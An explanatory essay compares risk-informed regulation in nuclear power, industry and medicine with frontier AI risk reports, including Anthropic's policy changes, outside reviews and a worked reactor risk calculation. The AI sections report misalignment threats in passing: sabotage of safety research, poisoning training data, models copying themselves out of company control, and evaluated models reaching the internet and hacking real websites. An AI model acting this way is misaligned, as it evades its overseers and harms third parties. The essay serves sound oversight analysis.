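# Risk-informed regulation in nuclear power, industry and medicine as a precedent for AI risk reporting

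## Estimated risk, acceptable risk and the question for AI

Risk-informed regulation governs dangerous activities using estimates of risk alongside engineering rules and expert judgement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, committed to this approach in 1995. British safety law and drug approval use related approaches. British law requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it while that is reasonable, and drug regulators compare a medicine's expected benefits with its harms. Each regime assesses the risk and applies an acceptance criterion, the stated test that an estimated risk must pass before an activity may go ahead.

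Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now publish risk reports, which describe the risks their models pose, their safeguards, and their reasons for going ahead. Whether the older regimes are a useful precedent for these reports depends on how far both their estimates of risk and their tests of acceptable risk carry over to AI.

### What an estimate of risk contains

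Engineers mostly use a definition that Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave for any hazardous undertaking. A risk, on their account, is the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Write each scenario as s, its likelihood as p and the damage it does as x, and the risk is the whole list:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

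Without likelihoods, a risk estimate is only a list of hazards. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is much smaller in an ocean liner than in a rowboat, because the liner is a safeguard. Better safeguards reduce the risk but never to zero, and engineers call what is left the residual risk.

People often shorten the three-part definition of risk to "probability times consequence", which the NRC accepts as one use of the definition. Kaplan and Garrick thought the shorthand misleading. It gives the same result, an average of 0.1 deaths a year, for an accident that kills one person once every ten years and an accident that kills 10,000 people once every 100,000 years. Hardly anyone would regulate the two in the same way.

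Likelihoods in this field are usually given as frequencies, such as 1 in 10,000 per year. The best-known is a reactor's core damage frequency, the estimated rate of accidents that would badly damage the fuel. A frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year means that a plant has the same small chance of such an accident every year, which adds up to about 0.4% over a working life of 40 years. Because the figure is per plant, the risk across many plants is higher. A hundred such plants would average one accident a century between them, and the chance of at least one in 40 years would be about a third.

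Nobody has observed a reactor for 10,000 years, so a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year has to be estimated. Kaplan and Garrick addressed this by distinguishing "frequency" from "probability", which people tend to mix up. They used "frequency" for how often something would happen over many repeated trials, even imaginary ones, and "probability" for a degree of belief. An analyst can then say that the frequency is probably around 1 in 10,000 per year, and that they are 90% sure it is no higher than 1 in 2,000. Two reactors can have the same central estimate but very different levels of uncertainty about it.

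Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 US report that first systematically quantified the risk of reactor accidents, said that any list of scenarios is finite and that they were worried about the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and proposed adding an "other" category to the list and estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. This works better for common events than for rare ones. If unlisted accidents happened once in ten years on average, a century without one would be almost impossible. If they happened once in 10,000 years, 99% of centuries would pass without one, so an accident-free century is very weak evidence that the true frequency is even lower. A new technology has an even shorter record to draw on.

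### Why the estimate does not settle what is acceptable

The NRC's *Risk Assessment in Regulation*, an introduction for the public, uses the example of driving to the store. Accidents on such trips are rare, and the injuries are usually slight. Suppose a driver knew that the chance of serious injury on the way was one in a million. The driver would still not know whether to go, because that also depends on the reason for the trip and the alternatives. The risk may be worth taking to buy insulin but not to buy a second bag of crisps, and it is not worth taking even for insulin if there is a pharmacy within a short walk.

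Kaplan and Garrick concluded that "considered in isolation, no risk is acceptable!" People accept a risk for the benefit that comes with it, and even then they should refuse if they could get the same benefit more safely or reduce the risk at small cost. On this view, the decision-maker lists the options with their costs, benefits and risks, and picks the one with the best mix. The risk attached to that option is acceptable, while a worse option's risk is unacceptable even if it is smaller.

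That advice works for the driver, who takes the risk and also gets the groceries. It works less well for someone who lives beside a reactor, bears a risk chosen by a power company, and may get little in return. Total benefits can exceed total costs even when that person faces a high risk. This is one reason for regulators to cap risk regardless of the benefits, and it partly explains why there is more than one kind of acceptance test.

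### Prescribed equipment, risk-based and risk-informed rules

For a long time regulators put neither question in numbers and instead told companies what to build. The NRC uses skydiving to explain this approach and two alternatives. A prescriptive rule could require every parachute to have a rip-cord. A performance-based rule could require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet and let the company choose the method. A third kind of rule could require each company to assess the risks of its own operation and reduce the largest contributors to accidents, so one company might fit automatic opening devices and another might train its jumpers better.

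American reactor rules were largely prescriptive at first. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999), a white paper that defined the agency's terms, most of the rules were based on experience, testing and expert judgement, without numerical estimates of risk. The regulator chose a set of accidents that a plant must withstand and required safety systems that could handle them with an engineering margin. This "deterministic" method explicitly considers what can go wrong and what the consequences would be. It accounts for likelihood only through the choice of accidents, without requiring anyone to state it.

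Svetlana Lawrence of Idaho National Laboratory writes in *Risk at the Center* (2026) that detailed NRC studies of five reactors in 1986 found much of the risk in places where deterministic analysis had not shown it. External events and common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several safeguards together, dominated the results. The studies used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method of listing accident sequences and estimating how often each would happen and what harm it would do.

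The Commission chose a "risk-informed" approach, in which regulators consider the PRA estimate alongside other factors, above all defence in depth. Defence in depth means having several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to disaster. The Commission declined to endorse what the white paper calls a "risk-based" approach, in which the decision rests on the estimate alone, because of the uncertainty in PRA, including doubt about whether the list of accidents is complete.

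Risk-based and risk-informed regulators can reach different decisions when the two kinds of evidence disagree. For example, a plant's owner might want to remove a backup cooling system, and the calculation might show almost no change in risk because the main system is so reliable. A risk-based regulator would have to agree, but a risk-informed one could refuse because safety would then depend on a single system and on the accuracy of one reliability estimate. Estimates can also justify loosening the rules, as the NRC intended. The white paper describes using them to remove unnecessary caution as well as to find places with too little.

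### Four forms of acceptance test

Once a regulator asks for an estimate, it needs something to compare the estimate with. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe tests from several industries, which fall into four forms:

- A fixed limit names a level of risk that an activity may not exceed, as in US aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.
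- A limit on added risk compares a new system with a baseline, as in the European transport rule that a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art.
- A duty to reduce risk further where reasonable, such as the British "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), obliges the operator to go on adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.
- A weighing of benefit against risk lets an activity go ahead if its expected benefits outweigh its harms, which is how regulators approve drugs.

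The choice of test can decide the outcome. An imaginary chemical plant with an estimated 1 in 50,000 chance per year of killing a given neighbour would pass a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000. It would fail a test of added risk if it replaced an older plant with a risk of 1 in 100,000. If a cheap valve would halve the risk, the duty to reduce risk would require the valve even though the plant already meets the limit. The result of weighing benefits against risk would depend on whether the plant makes a scarce medicine or another brand of paint.

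Regulators also combine the forms. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Risks in the hundredfold range between these limits get neither label, so the regulator has to judge them by something other than a fixed limit.

Frontier AI developers have mostly taken a different approach. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, they set capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards and stand in for a direct measure of risk. Such a threshold indicates that a model could help somebody do harm, but it often doesn't account for who is trying to do so or what other obstacles they face. It therefore captures at most part of how likely the harm is. The commitments attached to the thresholds can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’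 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' published safety policies, found many commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median.

### Safety cases and risk reports

Two kinds of document can convey a risk estimate to the people who must act on it. The older is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to other fields, including healthcare and high-rise buildings.

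In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into four parts: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope in which all of this holds. The acceptance criterion belongs in the objectives. In their sketch for an AI model, the risk is unacceptable if the model has a probability of 1 in 10 million per year or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The developer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe and has to argue otherwise. Test results and proof that the developer followed good procedure are not enough unless the argument explains why they show that the risk is acceptable.

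The risk report format imposes no such obligation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued for the format in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He wanted a report to gather all the significant evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk at a company, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' views, but thought it would be fine if the report made no specific claim about the level of risk. Developers can go further. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits to assessing the overall level of risk and to saying so when it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms.

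The same finding can therefore make a safety case fail and still appear in a good risk report. Suppose a developer estimates the chance of a disaster with 1,000 deaths at 1 in 100,000 per year. Under the objective that Buhl and colleagues sketched, the safety case fails because the risk is 100 times too high. A risk report that gives the same figure, with honest evidence and a list of safeguards, can still be good, even if the risk it describes meets no standard.

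Greenblatt considered this freedom an advantage. He wrote that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe would bias their judgement, especially because the company would very likely carry on even if the argument failed. He also set out the main objection to his proposal, which is that the burden of proof should lie with the developer. If others have to show that a model is dangerous, thin evidence leads to a launch instead of a pause. He agreed about the burden of proof, but expected that emphasising safety cases would in practice produce bad ones, which would not be alarming enough to make anyone act. As a compromise, he suggested letting developers include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it.

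Feakins and colleagues answer that his complaint fits bad safety cases, long known in their field as "paper safety", which are produced to rubber-stamp a decision already taken. They argue that a proper safety case collects evidence of risk from the start of development until the system is retired. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and test flights are only one step in showing that they are safe. This is a fair reply on how to gather evidence, but it does less to address Greenblatt's point about incentives, because a company that will go ahead whatever the safety case's conclusion has little reason to write a demanding one. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, the regulator can withhold a licence if the safety case is unpersuasive. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although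 most practitioners consider them effective.

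## How frontier AI risk reports judge risk today

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". This was close to an acceptance criterion, but the company dropped the promise in February 2026. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

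### The promise in version 2.2

Anthropic judged risk by capability thresholds and set no numerical limit on acceptable risk. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. A model that reached this threshold needed a set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, against both misuse of the model and theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Anthropic treated the risk as acceptable once those safeguards were in place.

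If the company's tests could not show that a model was well below a threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it. If it could then provide neither the required safeguards nor a temporary equivalent, it had to withdraw the model from use or, if the missing safeguards were for security, delete the model's weights. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until security was good enough.

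A footnote in the policy said that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's models would then add little extra risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. So even before the rewrite, the policy included the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk that one system adds to a chosen baseline.

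### Why Anthropic changed the policy

By early 2026 the thresholds were becoming hard to apply. One of them was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of policy updates that ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. Version 3.0 of the policy followed two weeks later, and by July four revisions had brought it to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

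Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem, since total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

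To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose three careless developers each add a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and a careful one adds 0.2%, for a total of about 3.2%. If the careful developer stops, the total falls to 3%. If it continues and its safety research cuts the others' risk by a tenth, the total falls to 2.9%. If the research cuts their risk by only a twentieth, the total is 3.05%, and stopping would be better. The argument depends on how much a company's presence improves its rivals' behaviour. That effect is hard to measure, and the company has an interest in overestimating it. Each of the other developers can make the same argument about itself.

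Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that a developer whose AI systems have wide access to sensitive assets make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. This is much like asking for a safety case. Anthropic itself commits to using its risk reports to describe its systems' capabilities, its monitoring and the level of risk. It expects to meet the recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

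Anthropic still has a duty to stop in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors and involve "highly capable" models. These are models that can replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost or that are dramatically accelerating AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its safeguards match theirs. Neither commitment applies in the more likely case, where some competitors are close behind and their precautions are poor or unknown, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

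### How a risk report reaches a decision

Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models on a given date, and also internal models that pose significantly more risk than earlier ones through misalignment or automated research. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model acts on aims its developers would reject. The policy sets out the following steps:

1. Anthropic's specialists choose the threat models, which are the specific ways in which a model could lead to catastrophe. They must cover at least chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development.
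2. They gather evidence on what each model can do and how it tends to behave, including test results from inside and outside the company.
3. They describe the safeguards in place and how well these work.
4. For each threat, they assess the residual risk. They also discuss whether the models have crossed the thresholds in the industry-wide recommendations and, where relevant, whether the company meets the matching standard of protection.
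5. They assess the overall risk.
6. They explain whether, and why, they believe the benefits justify the risks.
7. Colleagues criticise the draft, and usually some trusted outsiders do too.
8. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do next.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults about the policy, ordinarily receive the report only after step 8. At least 200 employees see it in full, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. These checks constrain the report's writers, but the people who approve the report also run the company that wants to release the model, and no one outside the company has to agree.

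The sixth step resembles the weighing of benefit against risk in drug approval, except that the AI developer, rather than a regulator, makes the final judgement. Anthropic doesn't specify a method for the comparison. It doesn't say how large a benefit would justify a given chance of catastrophe, or whether benefits to customers count the same as benefits to people who never use the product.

Outside review is compulsory when a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully judge the conclusions. It is also compulsory when the Trust asks for it, though that review may be private. For a full review, the reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice. Anthropic sends the reviewer the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. A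 reviewer can therefore embarrass the company by criticizing the report publicly, but has no power to delay a decision.

### When other developers' risks become part of the argument

Anthropic has extra duties if it concludes that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and if it justifies going ahead partly because its marginal contribution to that risk is small. It must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of staying at the frontier and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

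Anthropic has committed to say when a model's risk is significant in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small. Without that rule, a company could report that its model adds little to a dangerous situation and leave out how dangerous the situation is. But a marginal test has no fixed upper limit. As rivals' models become more dangerous, the baseline rises, and a model that would have looked reckless to release two years earlier can count as a small addition.

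### How Anthropic has rated its own risk

The company has published several assessments since October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, tried out the format on the models then in use. Its headline ratings have been in words:

| Published | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Misaligned autonomous action by deployed models | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
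| February 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | "very low" |
| February 2026 | Automated research and development | "very low" |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | "low" |

Anthropic's policy assigns no probability to "low" or "very low" and sets no numerical ceiling, although the company said the reports "quantify risk" when it introduced version 3.0. The policy also names no rating at which the company must stop, except in the two situations that depend on competitors.

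The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to a calculation. Its writers define the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. They divide the possible causes into misalignment that they know about, unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive (present across a broad range of inputs), and unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Each cause contributes the product of three factors:

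risk from one cause = (probability that it occurs) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of the harm that safeguards do not prevent)

This is close to Kaplan and Garrick's scenarios, likelihoods and consequences, except that the likelihoods are given in words instead of numbers. Unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and if it exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the catastrophe, but these phrases can't be multiplied. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 100 and another takes it to mean 1 in 10,000, their estimates of this part of the risk will differ a hundredfold, even if they both accept the whole argument.

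The factors also depend on one another. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that pervasive misalignment could remain unknown only if the company's tests and monitoring had already missed it, so there is little reason to expect the same safeguards to stop the harm. Nuclear engineers would call this a common-cause failure. Treating the last factor as independent of the first understates the risk. Anthropic partly allows for this by placing less confidence in safeguards against pervasive misalignment than against the other kinds.

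Together, the claims in the August report would support a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. It later attributed this uncertainty to incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. According to Mowshowitz, models in one evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when similar trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. This weakens the case for a low rating, which rests partly on the claim that a model attempting sabotage would probably get caught at some point. Raising the rating to account for uncertainty was cautious, but the ratings aren't tied to a scale, so an outsider can't tell whether one step up was enough.

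Mowshowitz also doubted the claim that the list of threats is sufficient. The August report considers eight pathways by which misalignment could lead to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, poisoned training data for future models and a model copying itself out of the company's control. He called the list reasonable, but argued that having an answer to eight dangers people have already thought of is little evidence about the others. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study made the same complaint about its list of accidents. Mowshowitz also noted that the report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats, although the incidents that changed its rating came from them.

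### What the August report disclosed

Greenblatt wanted risk reports to include unfavourable evidence, and Anthropic's August report includes a good deal of it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months of exchanges with contractors. It also disclosed that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that some agents with access to sensitive resources had operated without monitoring.

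The report also revealed a model that the public can't use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it appeared more powerful than the company's best released model. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for the released Mythos 5. A policy that applied only to public releases would not have covered this model, even though several of the threats, such as sabotage of the next model's training, would arise inside the company.

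Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind after reading this one. He wrote that he would have guessed Anthropic had made mistakes about as bad as those it disclosed, but not that it would choose to reveal them. His change of mind assumed that the company was not silently leaving out the worst mistakes, which readers of a redacted report cannot check.

### What METR agreed with and disputed

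Most of the published outside review has come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. It reviewed the 2025 pilot and then the section on automated research in the February 2026 report, where Anthropic argued that the risk was very low. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and METR kept this finding in an updated version of the review. A reviewer can reach such a finding without believing that the risk is high, but inadequate support for the conclusion would be enough for a safety case to fail.

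METR came closer to agreeing with the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about how near the company was to danger, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

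The reviewers had extensive private data for this work, but the public has seen little of it. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where important redactions were. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have read that evidence differently, but they cannot examine it to check METR's reading.

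The terms of review have varied. A separate review of the August report's misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a right of veto makes a favourable review weaker evidence, because readers never learn about the reviews that a company suppresses. Under the policy's stricter rules for a full outside review, the reviewer may not disclose confidential information but is otherwise free to publish criticism.

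Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) described a closer arrangement, in which a METR team will have "employee-like access" and publish its own risk assessments. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. That would address the complaint that outsiders judge a risk report by what its writers chose to include, though METR has no power over a release under this arrangement.

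### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have relied on capability thresholds and published findings for each model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement could be released only with safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. An internal group reviewed the evidence and advised the company's leaders, who made the decision. OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, much as Anthropic had in its footnote. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called for a review of a safety case before the external launch of a model that had reached a critical capability level.

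The December 2025 review of twelve developers' policies gives some idea of how these documents compare with risk management in older industries. It scored each policy on 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18%. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was still in force then, so the review predates the move to risk reports.

METR has also piloted an assessment across companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the misalignment risks from AI agents that developers use internally, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. Because one assessor looked at all four companies, readers can compare them without guessing whether one company's "low" is another's "very low".

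### Was the old promise worth keeping?

Part of the case for version 3 is that probably no company would have kept the earlier commitment. Greenblatt argued in 2025 that developers were unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrived soon. If that is right, a company that had promised to keep risk acceptable would either break the promise or persuade itself that it had kept it, which is the bias Greenblatt feared from safety cases.

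GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, partly agreed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argued that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, and that risk reports make developers more transparent. Its researchers also pointed out that the reports still depend largely on what a company says about itself. They feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They thought that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how its rivals react.

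The old policy set a point at which an outsider could say that the company had broken its word. Capability thresholds still do this to some extent, but Anthropic has rewritten two of them since February. One revision narrowed the threshold for novel biological weapons to models that can replace scarce human experts, and Mowshowitz worried that this ignores other routes to the same weapons.

The other concerned automated research, where one way to cross the threshold is for AI to help double the rate of progress. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research while slower growth in computing power halves it, so that measured progress stays the same. Under the July 2026 wording, this does not cross the threshold unless the models could also replace the company's whole research staff. Anthropic's reason is sensible, since it wants to detect runaway acceleration and this would not be a case of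 it. But the new wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the date the August report covers, and METR then thought it plausible that the models of that date had crossed the early warning threshold.

Mowshowitz accepts that developers must be able to loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never write strict ones. He objects that they do so too easily and while a decision is pending. He now expects any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find another way round it. He also expects them to act sensibly when a model is plainly dangerous but has technically crossed no threshold, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. On this view, the public is relying on the companies' judgement, and the written rules are a rough guide to it. Anthropic itself writes in its policy that the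 best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough.

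## How a probabilistic risk assessment reaches a number

Anthropic describes the risk from its models as "low" or "very low", while the owner of an American reactor can give a core damage frequency, which averages about 1 in 20,000 per year. Engineers estimate this frequency with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They break each possible accident down into events that happen often enough to be counted, such as a power cut or a generator failing to start, and then calculate how often those events would coincide.

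### What the number measures

The NRC's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis* describes three levels to which analysts can take the calculation. A Level 1 PRA follows each accident as far as core damage. A Level 2 PRA continues to the release of radioactive material from the containment, the strong sealed structure around the reactor. A Level 3 PRA estimates the harm outside the site, including illness, contaminated land and economic losses. Each level builds on the one before and needs further assumptions, for example about how molten fuel behaves or which way the wind blows.

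Level 1 produces the core damage frequency (CDF). *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) defines core damage as fuel damage serious enough that the radioactive material released from the fuel could significantly affect public health if it escaped. Often most of this material does not escape, so the NRC also uses the large early release frequency (LERF), which covers only accidents that release a lot of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected. Analysts can calculate LERF with a simplified Level 2 PRA. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) treats CDF as a stand-in for a nearby resident's risk of fatal cancer, and LERF as a stand-in for the risk of early death from radiation.

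The best-known reactor accidents show why the two measures differ. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, core damage began after about two hours, but the containment held in almost all the radioactive material. At Chernobyl in 1986, the release of radioactive iodine was about two million times larger than at Three Mile Island. It began almost at once, but evacuation started more than ten hours later. The release at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 was also large, but it began about nine hours after the evacuation did. Siu and colleagues therefore count all three as core damage and only Chernobyl as a large early release.

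### Event trees and fault trees

A PRA starts with a list of initiating events, which are disturbances that could lead to an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, a fire or an earthquake. For each one, analysts draw an event tree. The tree branches wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail, and each path through it is one accident sequence.

Take an illustrative plant with invented numbers. It loses power from the grid 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. Two diesel generators should then start, and either one can run the cooling pumps. Each has a 0.03 probability of failing. If both fail, the operators must restore power before the core overheats, and the probability that they don't manage it in time is 0.1. If the generators fail independently, the event tree has these outcomes:

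| After the grid fails | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 29,973 in a million | No core damage |
| Both generators fail, but power returns in time | 24.3 in a million | No core damage |
| Both generators fail, and power does not return in time | 2.7 in a million | Core damage |

The last row is the product of the four numbers along its path:

0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.0000027 per year

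That is about once in 370,000 years.

The 0.03 for each generator comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose the generator has a 0.01 probability of not starting, 0.015 of stopping too soon and 0.005 of being out of service for repairs. Any one of these would leave the plant without that generator, so analysts connect them with an "OR" gate and add the probabilities. (This slightly overstates the total, because it double-counts cases where two causes coincide.) When several things must all go wrong, as with the two generators, analysts use an "AND" gate and multiply the probabilities. A real fault tree continues down to parts with usable failure records, such as valves, batteries and switches.

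Analysts usually combine records from the whole industry with the plant's own, using a statistical method called Bayesian updating. If the industry's evidence carries the same weight as 3 failures in 100 starts, and the plant has had no failures in 50 starts, the updated estimate is 3 failures in 150 starts, or 0.02 per start. The estimate for a plant with a short record therefore depends mostly on industry data, and the plant's own results count for more as they accumulate.

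Later data have mostly supported these inputs. Siu and colleagues report that NRC studies of component performance generally agreed with the failure rates in earlier PRAs. The NRC also compared the actual reliability of five types of safety system with predictions. The results were reasonably consistent for four types, and there was too little data on the fifth. Early PRAs relied on expert judgement for the frequencies of initiating events, and these estimates turned out to be too high. So there is good evidence about the parts of the calculation that involve common events, but much less about whether analysts have combined the parts correctly.

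### Human error and common-cause failure

The operators' 0.1 probability of failure is harder to estimate than the generators' 0.03, because it depends on how a crew would act in an emergency it has probably never faced. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has argued that PRAs assume workers make far fewer mistakes than experience shows. The final frequency in this example is proportional to the operators' failure rate, so if the crew would fail 30% of the time instead of 10%, the estimate triples to 8.1 in a million.

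The assumption that the generators fail independently can cause a larger error. The same technician may have serviced both of them wrongly, or they may share contaminated fuel or stand in the same flooded basement. To allow for such common-cause failures, suppose that 5% of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both. The probability of losing both together is then 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015. The other 95% of failures remain independent, with a probability of 0.0285 for each generator. The new estimate is:

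0.03 × (0.0285² + 0.0015) × 0.1 ≈ 0.0000069 per year

The frequency of core damage has risen from 2.7 to 6.9 in a million, although neither generator has become less reliable. Almost two-thirds of the risk now comes from the shared cause.

A shared cause of failure also limits how far extra backup equipment can reduce the risk. If failures were independent, a third generator would cut the risk more than thirtyfold, to about 0.08 in a million. If the shared cause disables all three, the risk falls only from 6.9 to 4.6 in a million. Installing a different type of generator in another building could reduce the risk more than adding a third identical one beside the first two.

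Analysts can look up past common-cause failures in a database that the NRC's guidance recommends, but these failures are much rarer than single ones, so there is less evidence about them. In the example, the result is 3.5 in a million if the shared proportion is 1%, and 11 in a million if it is 10%.

### Adding up the sequences

A full PRA contains thousands of sequences. Analysts add up the frequencies of those that end in core damage to get the plant's CDF. Siu and colleagues collected recent CDF estimates for 61 American reactors, covering internal faults and external hazards such as earthquakes. The estimates ranged from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per year and averaged about 1 in 20,000. The average LERF for 55 reactors was about 4 in a million per year. The United States has roughly 100 reactors, so the average CDF implies a 0.5% chance of core damage somewhere in the country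 each year, or about 5% over ten years.

A total covers only the accidents the analysts included. Early PRAs covered reactors running at power, until a French study in 1990 showed that the risk during low-power operation and shutdown could be comparable under some conditions. Analysts began modeling fires in detail only after a serious fire in 1975 at Browns Ferry, a plant in Alabama. Most PRAs still cover only the reactor core, and the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this leaves out the spent fuel stored in pools nearby. Two plants' totals can therefore be compared only if they cover the same hazards.

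To express their uncertainty, analysts can give each input a range instead of a single value. A computer then draws a value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant whose CDF has a 90% chance of lying between 1 and 100 in a million. The median is 10 in a million, but the mean is 27 in a million because the small chance of a very high CDF raises it. The NRC compares the mean with its guidelines, so greater uncertainty about how high the CDF could be makes a plant look somewhat riskier.

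Siu and colleagues examined full PRAs from the 1980s. In most of them, the upper end of this 90% range was at least nearly ten times the lower end. The newer estimates that reactor owners send to the NRC usually come without a range. When analysts do publish one, it normally reflects doubt about the inputs, such as a pump's failure rate, but not the possibility that the model is wrong or that an important accident is missing from the list. The true uncertainty is therefore usually larger than the published range.

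### Standards and peer review

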